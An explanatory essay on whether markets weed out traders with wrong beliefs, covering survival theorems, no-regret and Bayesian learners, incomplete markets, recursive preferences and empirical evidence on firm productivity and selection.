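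Differences in savings rates can matter even more. If Ana saves 96% of her wealth each season and Ben saves 99%, his higher savings rate adds ln(0.99/0.96), or 0.0308, to the log of the ratio of his wealth to hers every season. His wrong belief subtracts only 0.0201, so the ratio doubles about every 65 seasons and Ana's share of total wealth shrinks toward zero. As Ben's share grows, the price of a wet claim falls toward $0.50. Ana can then buy a claim worth 60 cents for about 50, so she keeps making money at Ben's expense, but she spends more than she makes.

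### Why attitudes to risk mattered at first

*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley's first paper on the subject, also models traders by the rules they follow, not by what they want. Each trader has a rule for how much to save and a rule for how to divide the savings. As Blume and Easley later summarized the result, if one trader's rules always give the highest expected growth of wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices are what they would be if that trader were alone in the market. A trader who saves at the highest rate and follows the Kelly rule meets this condition.

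Such a trader might have *logarithmic utility*, meaning that she values every doubling of her consumption equally. People with logarithmic utility bet in proportion to the probabilities they assign, and save a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount factor. But other preferences are just as rational and lead to different bets. Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that this leaves a gap in the 1992 result, because if nobody in the market follows the Kelly rule, the traders who prosper most aren't necessarily the ones who predict best.

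A better forecaster can lose wealth relative to a worse one. Suppose Carl has logarithmic utility and believes that the chance of a wet season is 0.58. He holds nearly all the wealth, so a claim that pays $1 if the season is wet costs $0.58. Dora knows that the true chance is 0.6, so she sees that the claim is underpriced. She is also more willing to take risks than Carl, and her utility from wealth *W* is *W*^(2/3). To maximize her expected utility next season, she stakes about 64% of her money on wet claims. Her expected return is higher than Carl's, but her 64% stake is further from the true 60% than his 58% stake. If they save at the same rate, her wealth relative to his halves about every 290 seasons.

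In Sandroni's own model, traders choose how much to save and trade assets that pay uncertain dividends. Some traders have correct beliefs. He proves that among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper most, and those who don't are driven out of the market. Prices then converge to what they would be if everyone's beliefs were correct.

Dora's wealth grows relative to Carl's because she chooses to save more. Suppose that they both have a discount factor of 0.96. Carl saves 96% of his wealth. Dora sees a better investment than he does, and with her preferences that makes it worth putting off some consumption, so she saves about 96.5%. The extra saving adds 0.0049 per season to the log of her relative wealth, while betting too boldly subtracts 0.0024, so her relative wealth doubles about every 280 seasons.

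### The survival index

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend this result to a much wider class of economies. They study Pareto optimal allocations, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Competitive trade leads to such an allocation when markets are complete. Blume and Easley prove that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, assuming that the total amount available for consumption stays within fixed limits and that the value traders place on a little extra consumption grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

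The reasoning starts from the fact that no profitable trades remain in a Pareto-optimal allocation. Marginal utility is the value a trader places on a little more consumption. If Ana and Ben have no reason to trade further, then after any sequence of *t* seasons

**Ben's marginal utility ÷ Ana's = constant × (Ana's discount factor ÷ Ben's)^*t* × (Ana's probability for that sequence ÷ Ben's)**

The last term compares the probabilities that Ana and Ben gave at the outset to the sequence of seasons that occurred. If their discount factors are equal, the right-hand side grows by about 2% a season on average, because Ana's beliefs fit the seasons better. Ben's marginal utility therefore grows without limit relative to Ana's. Hers can't fall to zero, because she can never consume more than the whole economy produces. So his must rise without limit, which can happen only if his consumption goes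 to zero.

Preferences affect how fast Ben's consumption falls toward zero. With logarithmic utility, his marginal utility is one divided by his consumption, and his consumption eventually halves about every 34 seasons. If his marginal utility is instead one divided by the square of his consumption, each halving eventually takes about 69 seasons.

Blume and Easley also explain the result by what each trader is willing to sell. Ben is sure that about half of all seasons will be wet in the long run, so he sees almost no chance of a long history in which 60% are wet. He therefore sells Ana nearly everything he would own after such a history, in exchange for more consumption after the histories he expects. Such a history then occurs, and Ana owns nearly everything.

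This kind of trade requires complete markets, in which Ben and Ana can bet on every possible history. With incomplete markets, preferences can again affect who gains wealth, and the hypothesis can fail.

A single number combines the two things that decide survival:

**survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs**

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If Ana's discount factor is 0.96 and Ben's is 0.99, her index is −0.0408 and his is −0.0302, so Ben drives her out, as he did when we assumed those savings rates. He is so much more patient than Ana that he could put the chance anywhere between about 48% and 71% and still win.

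The theorem therefore supports Cootner's argument more than the 1992 model did, but only among equally patient traders. Later work has found exceptions even in complete markets. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) finds that attitudes to risk matter again when there are infinitely many traders, and *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) finds that a trader with correct beliefs can vanish under a more general type of preferences.

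Having the highest index does not guarantee survival either, because several traders may share it. Suppose Ben competes with an equally patient trader who believes the probability is 0.695, which is as far from the truth as Ben's 0.5 when measured by relative entropy. The log of their wealth ratio then moves randomly with no trend. Each trader at times holds nearly all the wealth and at other times almost none, and the price keeps moving between about $0.50 and $0.695.

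*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that with four or more possible events, some of the tied traders can vanish. A trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' does well only when events occur in nearly their true proportions. Chance keeps bringing such times back if there are two or three possible events, but eventually stops if there are four or more, for the same reason that a random walk in three dimensions eventually leaves its starting point for good. The trader in the middle then vanishes, even if her beliefs are exactly right and the others tie with her only because they are more patient.

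### How fast a trader must learn

Unlike real traders, Ana knew the true probability from the start. A Bayesian trader begins by assigning a probability to each of several possible models of the world (together these are her *prior*), then revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she observes outcomes. Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem also covers such traders. Other things being equal, traders whose prior includes the true model have the advantage, and among them, those with less to learn do better.

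Suppose a season can also be stormy. One trader already knows that a tenth of seasons are stormy and has to estimate only how the rest divide into wet and dry. Another must estimate both numbers. Both will learn the truth, but the second trader's estimates stay wrong for longer, which costs her wealth. By the formula in Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, her wealth relative to the first trader's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of seasons. Leaving aside a constant that depends on the priors, the ratio falls to about a tenth after 100 seasons and a hundredth after 10,000.

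*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025, revised 2026) compares Bayesians with a type of learner from computer science that tries to keep its *regret* low. These learners don't need a list of models or even a world with stable probabilities. In this market, regret is the total log growth a trader could have earned with the best fixed stakes, chosen with hindsight, minus what the trader actually earned.

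Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret. If 57 of the first 100 seasons are wet, the best stake in hindsight is 57%, and Ana's 60% gives her a regret of 0.19. With two possible events, her regret averages about 0.5 however long she trades. Ben's regret grows by about 0.02 every season.

A *no-regret learner* uses a method that guarantees that its regret per season goes to zero over time. The best methods for this market keep total regret after *T* seasons from growing faster than ln(*T*). Computer scientists have usually counted that as success.

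To find out whether such a learner survives, Easley and colleagues subtract one trader's regret from another's. The best stakes in hindsight are the same for both, so they cancel. If the traders save at the same rate and start with equal wealth, then

**ln(first trader's wealth ÷ second trader's wealth) = second trader's regret − first trader's regret**

A trader therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount. A learner whose regret is ln(*T*) does not survive against someone whose regret stays constant. After a million seasons, her regret per season is only about 0.000014, but her total regret is about 13.8 and her relative wealth is roughly a millionth of what it was. She would also vanish if her regret were 2 × ln(*T*) and her competitor's were ln(*T*), even though both count as excellent learners.

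The condition depends on wealth compounding. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions or online retail, where each period's profits may add up rather than compound, a slow learner can keep making profits. Slow learning becomes a problem again if profits determine how much the learner can bid or invest next time.

A Bayesian's regret stays bounded if her list of models is finite and includes the true one. Suppose she starts with four models, gives each a probability of one-quarter, and always bets her current beliefs. She ends up with as much money as if she had split her wealth equally among four managers, each of whom always bet according to a different model. The manager with the true model started with a quarter of the money, so she always has at least a quarter of what she would have had if she had known the truth from the start. Her regret, measured in log wealth, therefore never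 exceeds ln(4), or about 1.4.

Any learner whose regret keeps growing will see its share of wealth shrink toward zero in competition with the Bayesian trader. Easley and colleagues caution that the known guarantees for no-regret methods only limit regret in the worst case, and that how much regret these methods typically have in such a market is an open question. But in one of their simulations, a Bayesian and a no-regret learner choose from the same three models, one of which is true, and the Bayesian drives out the no-regret learner.

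### Small mistakes are fatal in the end

The Bayesian loses her advantage if the true model is missing from her list. She then settles permanently on the closest model she has, and her regret grows in proportion to time, as Ben's does. Her share of wealth therefore shrinks toward zero against any no-regret learner, however small her error.

A small error can take a long time to matter. Let *ε* be the difference between the true probability and the closest one on the Bayesian's list. Easley and colleagues calculate how long she can expect to hold more than half the wealth, assuming she has already settled on her closest model. The table gives their upper limits on how this time grows as *ε* shrinks, along with examples calculated from their equation. The entries for the no-regret learners are based on regret of exactly ln(*T*) or √*T*.

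| Competitor | Survival time grows no faster than | Seasons if *ε* = 0.1 | Seasons if *ε* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the truth among four equally likely models | 1/*ε*² | 70 | 6,900 |
| No-regret learner with regret ln(*T*) | 1/*ε*³ | 250 | 52,000 |
| No-regret learner with regret √*T* | 1/*ε*⁴ | 2,450 | 25 million |

If each period lasted a year, an error of one percentage point would hardly matter against any of these competitors. But an algorithm that trades every second goes through 52,000 periods in less than 15 hours.

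Easley and colleagues also simulated a contest between a Bayesian and a no-regret learner. The true chance of an event was 0.7, and the nearest model on the Bayesian's list was 0.8. The no-regret learner had 0.7 among its options but had to learn by trial that it was the best. During the first 10,000 of a million periods, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the simulation, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

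A Bayesian with the right model on her list can still fail to learn it if she updates carelessly. Suppose that each period she randomly gives slightly too much or too little weight to new evidence compared with old, and that these errors average out to zero. They still do lasting damage because their effects multiply. If she multiplies the weight of her accumulated evidence by 0.9 in one period and 1.1 in another, 99% of it remains. After 1,000 periods of such errors, the original evidence typically keeps less than 1% of its weight. Her beliefs keep shifting with recent events and never settle on the truth, so her regret also grows in proportion to time.

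A Bayesian who updates perfectly has the opposite problem when the world changes, because she has too much old evidence. Suppose the chance of a wet season is 75% for 200 seasons and then drops to 25% for 100. Her list of models includes both probabilities. By the end she has typically seen 175 wet seasons and 125 dry ones, so she still puts nearly all her belief in the 75% model. She therefore stakes about 75% on wet claims throughout the last 100 seasons, even though most of them are dry.

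Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to add 1/*t*² to the probability of every model after the update in each period *t*, so that no model becomes too improbable to recover. If the world doesn't change, regret very probably stays below a constant, as it does for an ordinary Bayesian. If the world changes a few times from one model on the list to another, regret grows only like ln(*T*).

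The second remedy is for a trader whose list may not include the right model. She starts as a Bayesian but tracks how a no-regret method would have done, and switches to it permanently if she falls far enough behind. The threshold has to be high, since a Bayesian with the right model can also fall behind for a while through bad luck. If the right model is on her list, she will almost certainly never switch, and her expected regret stays constant. If it isn't, she avoids the steady losses of a mistaken Bayesian, but her regret may still grow slightly faster than √*T*, and a competitor who had the right model from the start will eventually take her wealth.

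## When do traders with wrong beliefs survive?

Ana takes Ben's wealth because she can sell him bets he overvalues. This requires a market for those bets, and many such markets don't exist. Few people can insure against a fall in their own wages, for example, or bet on next year's house prices in their own street.

### When some bets are missing

An example in Blume and Easley's 2008 survey shows how an accurate trader can lose in such a market. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally patient and can invest in only one asset, which always doubles their money. Ana knows this, but Ben is always certain that it will triple his. With the preferences in the example, people save more when they expect a higher return, so Ana reinvests 25% of her wealth each period and Ben reinvests 37.5%. They earn the same return, so Ben's wealth relative to Ana's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth,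 Ana holds less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

Ana is right to save less than Ben, because given what the asset really pays, saving as much as he does would make her worse off. She would like to sell him a claim that pays only if the asset triples, since he would buy it and she would never have to pay out, but nobody can trade such a claim. Blume and Easley admit the example is contrived. In a more complicated version, adding the missing asset makes the optimist vanish.

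Optimists can also bid up an asset's price so high that the asset will earn little. An accurate trader who sees this may sensibly spend more now and save less.

*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that the problem is much more general. When there are fewer assets than possible events, traders can hold different beliefs and still want the same trades. Suppose the true chances of a wet, dry and stormy season are 50%, 30% and 20%. Traders can buy a bond that pays $1 in any season and a share that pays $2 in a wet season, $1 in a dry one and nothing in a stormy one. The share pays $1.30 on average, and a trader who believes the chances are 60%, 10% and 30% also expects $1.30. If she consumes the same amount in every season, she values both assets exactly as an accurate trader does. She overestimates the chance of a storm, but other traders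 can't profit from her mistake unless they can also trade something like storm insurance.

This trader's mistake has no effect on prices, but Coury and Sciubba also construct an example in which a surviving trader's mistake does. They start with two identical traders, who have no reason to trade with each other, and make one slightly less patient. Her impatience alone would make her want to borrow and spend. But if she also overestimates the chance of a bad season, she wants to save for it, and the two motives can cancel exactly. She then survives on her own income, even though her survival index is lower than the other trader's. If she learned the true chance of a bad season, she would start to borrow, and prices would change.

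Both traders survive in this example because neither of them trades. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied two traders who do keep trading in an incomplete market. As Coury and Sciubba report, they found conditions under which one trader must vanish or both must repeatedly come close to vanishing, even if both are equally patient and have correct beliefs. In one of Beker and Chattopadhyay's examples, a patient trader with correct beliefs vanishes. So missing markets weaken the link between being right and getting rich, but they don't always protect traders who are wrong. By contrast, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) study traders who can each use only some of the assets, with each trader's opportunities including the next one's. If all of them are equally patient and have correct beliefs, they all survive.

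### When the market pays people to take risks

A *noise trader* is someone who trades on information that is irrelevant to what an asset will pay. In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described a market in which noise traders can earn more on average than rational ones. The noise traders' moods move the price unpredictably, which makes the asset riskier for everyone. Rational traders therefore hold less of it, while optimistic noise traders hold more and earn the higher average return that compensates for the risk.

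Blume and Easley reply that this does not show that noise traders survive. The 1990 model fixes the number of noise traders by assumption, so they cannot die out. A trader can also have a high average return and still be ruined, like the one in the earlier example who put everything into wet claims.

However, some errors help a trader's wealth grow. Suppose each dollar in a risky asset becomes $1.50 or $0.70 with equal probability, an average gain of 10%, while cash earns nothing. An accurate but very cautious trader might put 25% of her wealth into the asset, and her wealth would typically grow by about 2% a period. An equally cautious trader who underestimates the risk might put in 67%, which happens to be the best fraction for long-run growth, and his wealth would typically grow by about 3.3%. If they save at the same rate, his wealth outgrows hers because his mistake offsets his caution.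 De Long and colleagues used this possibility in a second paper, in 1991, where noise traders underestimate the risks specific to individual assets.

But as Coury and Sciubba note, this early work took prices as given. In a real market, the overconfident traders would bid up the risky asset as they grew richer. If its price rose by 10%, its average gain would disappear, along with the reward for holding more of it.

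The 1991 paper also argued that noise traders could thrive as a group even if each of them eventually failed, because a few would do extremely well. Blume and Easley test this argument with a model in which each trader bets on a separate coin. Suppose every coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each dollar staked on the correct side pays $2. Accurate traders stake 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails, while noise traders stake 90% on heads and 10% on tails. If nobody spends anything, the noise traders' expected wealth grows by 16% a round and the accurate traders' by only 4%, even though a typical noise trader loses about 25% a round.

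After 100 rounds, roughly nine-tenths of the noise traders' expected wealth comes from the possibility that a coin lands heads at least 90 times. That has a chance of about one in 40 billion, so a group of a million noise traders would almost certainly include nobody that lucky. De Long and colleagues assumed an infinitely large group, which always contains enough lucky members. Any real group is finite, so it eventually has no members lucky enough, and its share of the wealth goes to zero.

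### When the economy grows

Blume and Easley's theorem for complete markets assumes that total consumption stays within fixed limits. If consumption grows forever, traders' preferences matter again, specifically how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they become richer. Economists measure this by the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if the coefficient is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if the coefficient is 3.

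For traders whose coefficient stays the same at every level of wealth, Blume and Easley's calculation amounts to adding one term to the survival index:

**adjusted index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy − risk aversion × growth rate**

Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a season and Ana and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.96. Ana's beliefs are correct and her coefficient is 3, so her index is −0.0408 − 0.06, or −0.101. Ben's relative entropy is 0.0201 and his coefficient is 1, so his index is −0.081 and he dominates. Ana expects to be richer later, when an extra dollar will mean less to her, so she prefers to spend more now. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen without any uncertainty, so fear of risk is not the cause.

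In 2008, Hongjun Yan published a similar index for growing economies, which combines patience, accuracy and risk aversion. The trader with the lowest score survives. If all traders have the same constant coefficient of risk aversion, the risk-aversion term cancels and accuracy again determines who survives. According to an early version of a paper by Jaroslav Borovička (2011), Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed that traders with the same preferences but less accurate beliefs still vanish if their risk aversion stays within fixed limits as they become richer or poorer.

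### When caution and patience come apart

In standard models, one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone consumption. A person with a risk aversion of 5 has an *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* of 1/5. If the return on saving rises by one percentage point, she plans for her consumption to grow a fifth of a point faster. The two attitudes don't logically have to be linked, and many financial economists use Epstein-Zin preferences, which give each its own number.

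Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that under recursive preferences, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive or dominate, even if markets are complete and all traders are equally patient. A type of trader survives if its wealth grows faster than its rival's whenever the rival holds almost all the wealth. In that situation, the rival's beliefs set prices.

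The following example uses formulas from *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture from the open-source teaching project QuantEcon. Total consumption fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2% a year. One trader has correct beliefs, and the other permanently overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. Both have a risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of two-thirds. The table shows how much faster or slower each trader's wealth grows than the other's, in percentage points a year.

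| Source of the difference | Optimist, when nearly extinct | Accurate trader, when nearly extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for bearing risk | +0.20 | 0 |
| Effect of volatility | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Saving | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Total | +0.04 | +0.05 |

When the accurate trader sets prices, the optimist borrows to hold twice her wealth in the risky asset. She earns more on average, but larger fluctuations reduce her compound growth. She also spends more, because people with an elasticity below 1 save less when they expect high returns. Even so, her wealth grows slightly faster than the accurate trader's.

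When the optimist sets prices, she bids up the risky asset until it pays no more on average than the safe one. The accurate trader then holds only the safe asset, which avoids the volatility without lowering the average return, and saves more than the optimist. Each trader therefore gains on the other when poor, so both survive.

Which traders survive depends on the elasticity. At a risk aversion of 5, the formulas imply that the optimist vanishes if the elasticity is below about 0.53, both types survive if it is between 0.53 and 1.2, and the optimist dominates if it is higher. The standard model's value of 0.2 falls in the first range. In general, both types can survive only if risk aversion is greater than one divided by the elasticity. If risk aversion is smaller than that, whichever type gets far enough ahead can take over, so luck may determine which one survives.

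Pessimists find it harder to survive because they avoid the asset that pays more. In one of QuantEcon's examples, with risk aversion up to 6, a trader who underestimates growth by half a percentage point survives alongside an accurate one only if the elasticity is about 2 or higher. She survives because she bets so heavily on bad times that she expects large profits, so she saves more.

Borovička describes the ranges in which less accurate traders survive or dominate as broad and plausible, but the advantages in the table are tiny. With an advantage of 0.04 percentage points a year, the optimist would need about 1,700 years to double her wealth relative to the other trader's.

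Wrong beliefs can spread much faster in other models with these preferences. *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Agents and Long-Run Risk* (Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms, 2016, preliminary draft) studies a well-known theory that shares earn so much more than safe assets because changes in economic growth last for a very long time, which makes shares risky. Investors who think the changes fade sooner buy more shares and quickly gain wealth, even if they are wrong and start with very little. In the draft's main calibration, the extra return on shares falls by 2 percentage points within a century.

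### When a trader with little wealth still moves prices

Friedman's argument assumes that traders who have lost their money no longer matter. This is nearly right for next season's prices. If Ben holds 1% of the wealth and Ana holds the rest, and both have logarithmic utility, a claim on a wet season costs 59.9 cents, and its true value is 60 cents.

Ana and Ben can trade a claim that pays $1 after a thousand seasons if at most half of them were wet. Ana correctly puts the chance at about one in ten billion, but Ben thinks it is slightly better than even. If total consumption is constant and we ignore interest, the price is about half a cent, or some 50 million times the expected payment. Ben's belief accounts for nearly all of that price. Ana does sell him such claims, but each one would leave her poorer if it paid out. By the time the price has fallen to half a cent, she has promised him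 nearly everything she would own in that case, so she won't sell more at a lower price.

Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield argued in 2006 that irrational traders can influence the prices of ordinary assets even as their share of the wealth becomes negligible. Part of an asset's value comes from what it pays in extreme circumstances. If people are very risk-averse, that part can be large, and it depends on the traders who have bet on those extremes. *Market selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2020) derives separate conditions for surviving and for affecting prices, which cover a wide range of preferences and beliefs.

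In some economies, traders' influence on prices does disappear with their wealth. In Borovička's model, interest rates and the price of the risky asset approach what they would be without the type of trader whose share of wealth is shrinking. A trader can also survive without influencing prices, like the one who feared storms in a market without storm insurance.

### When the long run is too long

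Even where accurate traders are certain to win, it may take centuries. QuantEcon's lecture also follows the optimist who overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points under standard preferences, where she must eventually vanish. If she and the accurate trader start out equal, she has a 24% chance of being ahead after 200 years, 13% after 500 years and 6% after 1,000. Her relative wealth halves about every 140 years on average with a risk aversion of 1, but takes nearly 700 years to halve with a risk aversion of 5, because cautious traders bet less on their disagreements.

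Selection is slow here because the evidence against her is weak. An economist estimating average growth would need about 400 years of annual data before an error of this size reached two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. Trading more often wouldn't speed up selection much, because evidence about long-run growth accumulates only over decades. By contrast, a contest between the algorithms in Easley and colleagues' model can end within hours if every second brings a new, independent event to bet on.

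Under standard preferences, selection again speeds up with the square of the error, so a trader who overestimates growth by one percentage point loses relative wealth 25 times as fast as one whose error is 0.2 points. With a risk aversion of 1, her relative wealth would halve in less than six years. But Pohl and colleagues note that because selection can take so long, irrational investors can significantly affect prices even in models where they eventually vanish.

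### When disagreement keeps coming back

Traders in these models live forever, and their beliefs have no effect on the events they bet on. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Roger Farmer dropped both assumptions in a 2023 paper. In their economy, the probability of an event each week equals the population's average belief about it, as might happen with consumer confidence. People revise their beliefs after every event, giving the latest one about 2% of the weight. They live for 50 years on average, and a newcomer with a random belief replaces each person who dies. Markets are complete, and everyone bets in proportion to their beliefs.

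Survivors' beliefs converge within a few years because everyone sees the same events, but newcomers keep adding disagreement. The market price never settles on the true probability, because the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, while the true probability in this economy is the unweighted average. In the review *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) calls this a market failure, since prices "do not help agents coordinate on 'truth'."

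The betting also produces extreme inequality. Suppose a newcomer thinks the chance of an event is 90% when its price and true probability are both 50%. Her wealth rises by 80% each week the event happens and falls by 80% each week it doesn't. Ignoring the small revisions to her beliefs, five weeks of each outcome would leave her with 0.6% of her original wealth. Most of what she loses is future income that she has pledged.

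Bouchaud and Farmer reported inequality close to that of real countries. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 if one person has everything, was 0.70, and median wealth was 39% of the average. Toda (2026), a September 2026 comment in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, shows that their program followed family lines for 300 years and averaged each line's wealth over 250 dates before measuring inequality. Averaging evens out differences between rich and poor members of the same line, so these figures don't describe wealth at any one time. At the end of the same simulation, the Gini coefficient is 0.883, and median wealth is only about 0.5% of the average.

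After Toda's correction, Bouchaud and Farmer's result no longer closely matches real economies, whose coefficients range from 0.55 to 0.87 in their comparison. Toda also finds no proof of their claim that the largest fortunes follow a power law. But their main mechanism still holds, and it produces more inequality than they thought.

Disagreement can also last among traders who never die, if they pay some attention to the market. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the standard selection model to traders whose beliefs depend partly on the market's consensus. Suppose the true chance of a wet season is 60%. Ben's own estimate is 50% and another trader's is 70%, but each bets on a belief halfway between their own estimate and the market price. If Ben holds nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 50%, so the other trader bets on a chance close to 60% and gains on Ben.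 If the other trader holds nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 70%, so Ben bets on a chance close to 60% and gains instead. Both therefore survive, and the price is exactly right when they are equally rich, although neither ever learns the true chance.

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) also finds lasting coexistence between rational and less rational traders, but it simply assumes that each group benefits from the other's presence.

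The table lists the assumptions behind these results. Each row takes the other conditions of the standard model as given, including equal patience.

| Assumption | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Traders can bet on every event | Less accurate traders vanish | Accurate traders may vanish, and mistaken ones may survive |
| Prices respond to traders' wealth | Bold traders bid away the reward for risk | Overconfident traders can outgrow cautious, accurate ones |
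| Total consumption stays within limits | Risk aversion doesn't affect who survives | Differences in risk aversion can outweigh accuracy |
| One number sets both risk aversion and willingness to wait | The more accurate trader dominates | Both may survive, or the less accurate one may dominate |
| Influence on prices shrinks with wealth | Prices come to reflect the survivors' beliefs | Nearly bankrupt traders can still distort some prices |
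| Conditions stay the same for long enough | Even small errors are eventually fatal | Slightly mistaken traders can stay rich for centuries |
| No newcomers, and beliefs and events don't depend on the market or on opinion | Disagreement ends when the less accurate vanish | Disagreement can last forever |

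## How strongly do real markets weed out firms and traders?

An industry can become more productive in three ways. Its worst firms may close, its best firms may take market share from the others, or firms may improve by learning and by copying one another. Only the first two are market selection. If every firm doubled its output per worker and kept its market share, the industry would become twice as productive without any market selection.

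### Which firms close

About half of new firms close within five years, as Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) note in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*. Firms might fail at random, so to show selection we also need to know whether the firms that close are worse than the others, and in what respect.

It is hard to measure how strongly markets weed out unproductive firms, because most data sets record a firm's revenue but not how many units it sold. Economists therefore usually measure productivity as revenue per unit of input. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. One makes 100 loads and sells them for $90 each, taking in $9,000. The other makes only 80 loads but takes in $9,600, because its nearest rival is an hour away and it can charge $120 each. The usual measure ranks the second plant as 7% more productive, even though it makes fewer loads from the same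 inputs.

*Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this problem by studying US industries with separate data on prices and quantities. It covered products that hardly differ between producers, such as concrete, white bread and cardboard boxes. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, while plants with high revenue per unit of input tended to charge higher ones. Efficiency and strong demand both help a plant survive, and earlier studies understated the effect of each because they did not separate the two.

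Selection for efficiency is therefore stronger than the older studies suggested, but a plant can also survive because its customers will pay more. The second concrete plant is inefficient but stays open because it is profitable. Alchian's condition for survival is profit, so the surviving plants are not necessarily efficient.

How long an inefficient plant lasts depends on how easily its customers can go elsewhere. Wet concrete hardens if a truck has to carry it far, so each area is nearly a separate market. Chad Syverson's *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004) therefore compares areas where concrete plants are close together with areas where they are far apart. Where plants were close together, the least efficient ones were missing, average efficiency was higher, and efficiency varied less between plants.

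New plants charge less than established ones, so the revenue measure hides an advantage they have. Even so, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found in *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (2016) that new plants start out much smaller than their established competitors and close the gap slowly, even in industries where everyone sells nearly the same thing. The new plants were smaller because they had less demand for their products, which takes years to build, and not because they were less efficient.

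### How different the survivors are

Competition does not remove every firm that falls well short of the best. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile.

The gaps in China and India are larger, at more than five to one. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that allocating labor and capital among firms as efficiently as in the United States would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India, even if no individual firm became more productive.

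Output per worker varies even more than these figures suggest, partly because some firms have better machines. In the United Kingdom, Dosi and colleagues find that a firm one standard deviation above its sector's average produces more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it. But their sectors are broad, so some of the firms they compare make quite different products. In Italian manufacturing, Dosi, Grazzi and Tomasi (2012) describe a group of dynamic firms alongside a larger group of firms with much less advanced technology.

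A less productive firm may survive because it has loyal customers or cheap labor, so a wide gap in productivity doesn't prove that selection has failed. Evidence about management is harder to explain this way. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, and scored how each firm tracked production, set targets and rewarded staff. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, as the market selection hypothesis predicts. But Bloom and Van Reenen also found a long tail of very badly managed firms still in business. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

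A firm with a low interview score might still have good reasons for managing differently. Bloom and four colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that didn't get it (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, so these firms had been earning well below their maximum profit. The researchers concluded that the owners had mostly lacked information about the better practices. Competitors had not driven the firms out, apparently because limits on managers' time kept the better-run firms from expanding.

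Stephen Enke expected long and active competition to leave only firms at or near the best position. That did not happen in the Indian textile industry, because well-run firms stayed small and so took few customers from badly run ones.

### Whether better firms grow

To measure selection through growth, economists split the change in an industry's average productivity into two parts. The *within* part comes from firms becoming more or less productive. The *between* part comes from workers or sales moving to firms that are more or less productive than average.

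Suppose two firms employ 50 people each. One produces $120,000 per worker and the other $80,000, so the average is $100,000. A year later the figures are $124,000 and $82,000, and two workers have moved from the second firm to the first. The average has risen by $3,840. Improvement within the firms accounts for $3,020 of this, and the two workers' move accounts for $820, or 21%.

Dosi and colleagues made this calculation for manufacturing in four countries between 2000 and 2007, using data on 36,144 firms with at least 20 employees. In the median sector, the movement of jobs between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom. In Germany the figure was −1%, because jobs moved slightly toward less productive firms. Nearly all the growth came from firms becoming more productive themselves, and larger firms contributed more of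 it than smaller ones.

Selection does not appear stronger in these figures for the United States and the United Kingdom, even though governments there regulate business less. No industry stands out consistently across countries either. In textiles, the movement of jobs accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France but made a negative contribution in the other three countries.

A rough calculation from the French figure shows how slowly better firms gain jobs. Suppose that productivity in a sector grows by 3% a year and that a tenth of this, 0.3%, comes from jobs moving to better firms. Suppose also that the sector has only two firms, each starting with half the jobs, and that one produces 2.7 times as much per worker as the other. That is the typical French gap between a firm one standard deviation above average and one a standard deviation below. The better firm's share of the jobs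 would then rise from 50% to about 50.3% in the first year. At that rate, the better firm would take more than 50 years to have twice as many jobs as the other.

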